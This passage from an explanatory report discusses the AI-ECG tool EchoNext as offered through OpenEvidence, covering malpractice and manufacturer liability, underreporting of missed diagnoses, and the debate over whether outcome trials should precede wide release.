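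OpenEvidence removes some of this confusion, because the person who sees the result is the person who asked for it. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* confirms that the patients' physicians did not know EchoNext was running during the silent run. They therefore could not be blamed for the 45% of flagged patients who had no scan. A doctor who submits a tracing knows that the software is analyzing it. Suppose she works one shift at an urgent care clinic, submits the ECG of a man with a cough and receives a flag after he has gone home. She would be wise to treat it like any other unexpected test result by telling him, ordering the scan or making sure another doctor has agreed to, and writing it in his record.

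Under American malpractice law, which varies by state, a clinician is generally judged by whether a reasonably careful colleague would have acted the same way. Courts have decided few cases on AI alerts, so what follows is inferred from that general rule. A doctor who ignores a flag without a reason is at legal risk if the patient later collapses. The risk is greater for one who sends a breathless patient home because EchoNext raised no flag, since the official text forbids relying on the result in that way. A doctor who orders a scan after a false alarm faces little risk, because a scan is the intended response. Doctors therefore have a legal incentive to order more scans.

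The manufacturer is responsible for defects in the software and for inadequate warnings. FDA clearance gives it little protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that patients could still sue the maker of a 510(k) device under state law. But the warnings on these products are so broad that a company can cite them in response to most complaints about a missed case. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it sometimes lets courts presume a defect when the technical evidence is too complex for the injured person to prove one.

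Regulators may never hear of many missed cases. American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused, but doctors' offices are exempt. A patient whose valve disease EchoNext missed may also see a different doctor a year later, who does not know that the software cleared the tracing. Hospitals are not well prepared either. *Building an AI-Enabled Cardiac Care Pathway* (Hodson, 2026), an article that relies mainly on a Philips executive, reports that 70% of clinicians have no clear process for monitoring AI tools.

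### Outcome trials first, or release first

One argument for requiring trials before clearance is that, in the trials already done, many flagged patients did not get a scan, and the London stethoscope did not raise the number of heart failure diagnoses. The FDA cleared EchoNext before results from its randomised trial were available. Elias told Physics World in 2025 that producing the right clinical evidence was his "number one priority", and the trial in eight emergency departments was due to end in 2026.

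Wide release also makes later trials harder, since doctors in the comparison group can submit the same ECGs to the software themselves. Payment may also encourage use before the evidence supports it. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each AI assessment of an ECG. The commentary *Two new artificial intelligence products that can improve cardiac care* (employercoverage, 2026) describes EchoNext as promising but predicts that it will raise employers' costs.

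In TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*, Travis Zack, OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, argues against delay. He says that authorised tools otherwise stay in wealthy academic hospitals for years because procurement is slow, while community practices, where doctors have the least time, go without. Other arguments against delay are that the ECG already exists, that an ultrasound scan is painless, and that few diagnostic tests in routine use had to pass an outcome trial first. Waiting can also harm people with undiagnosed heart failure.

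Zack's argument is strongest for patients who already have symptoms and live far from a cardiologist. It is weaker for healthy people, who would receive most of the false alarms and for whom the benefit of finding mild disease is least certain. Zack also treats a trial as a delay, but it need not be one. EAGLE enrolled its patients in only eight months, and the Taiwanese mortality trial followed its patients for only 90 days. OpenEvidence could open EchoNext to randomly chosen practices a few months before the rest and compare what happened to their patients. The comparison would have to include all of each practice's patients, not only those whose ECGs a doctor chose to submit, and would require hospital and death records.
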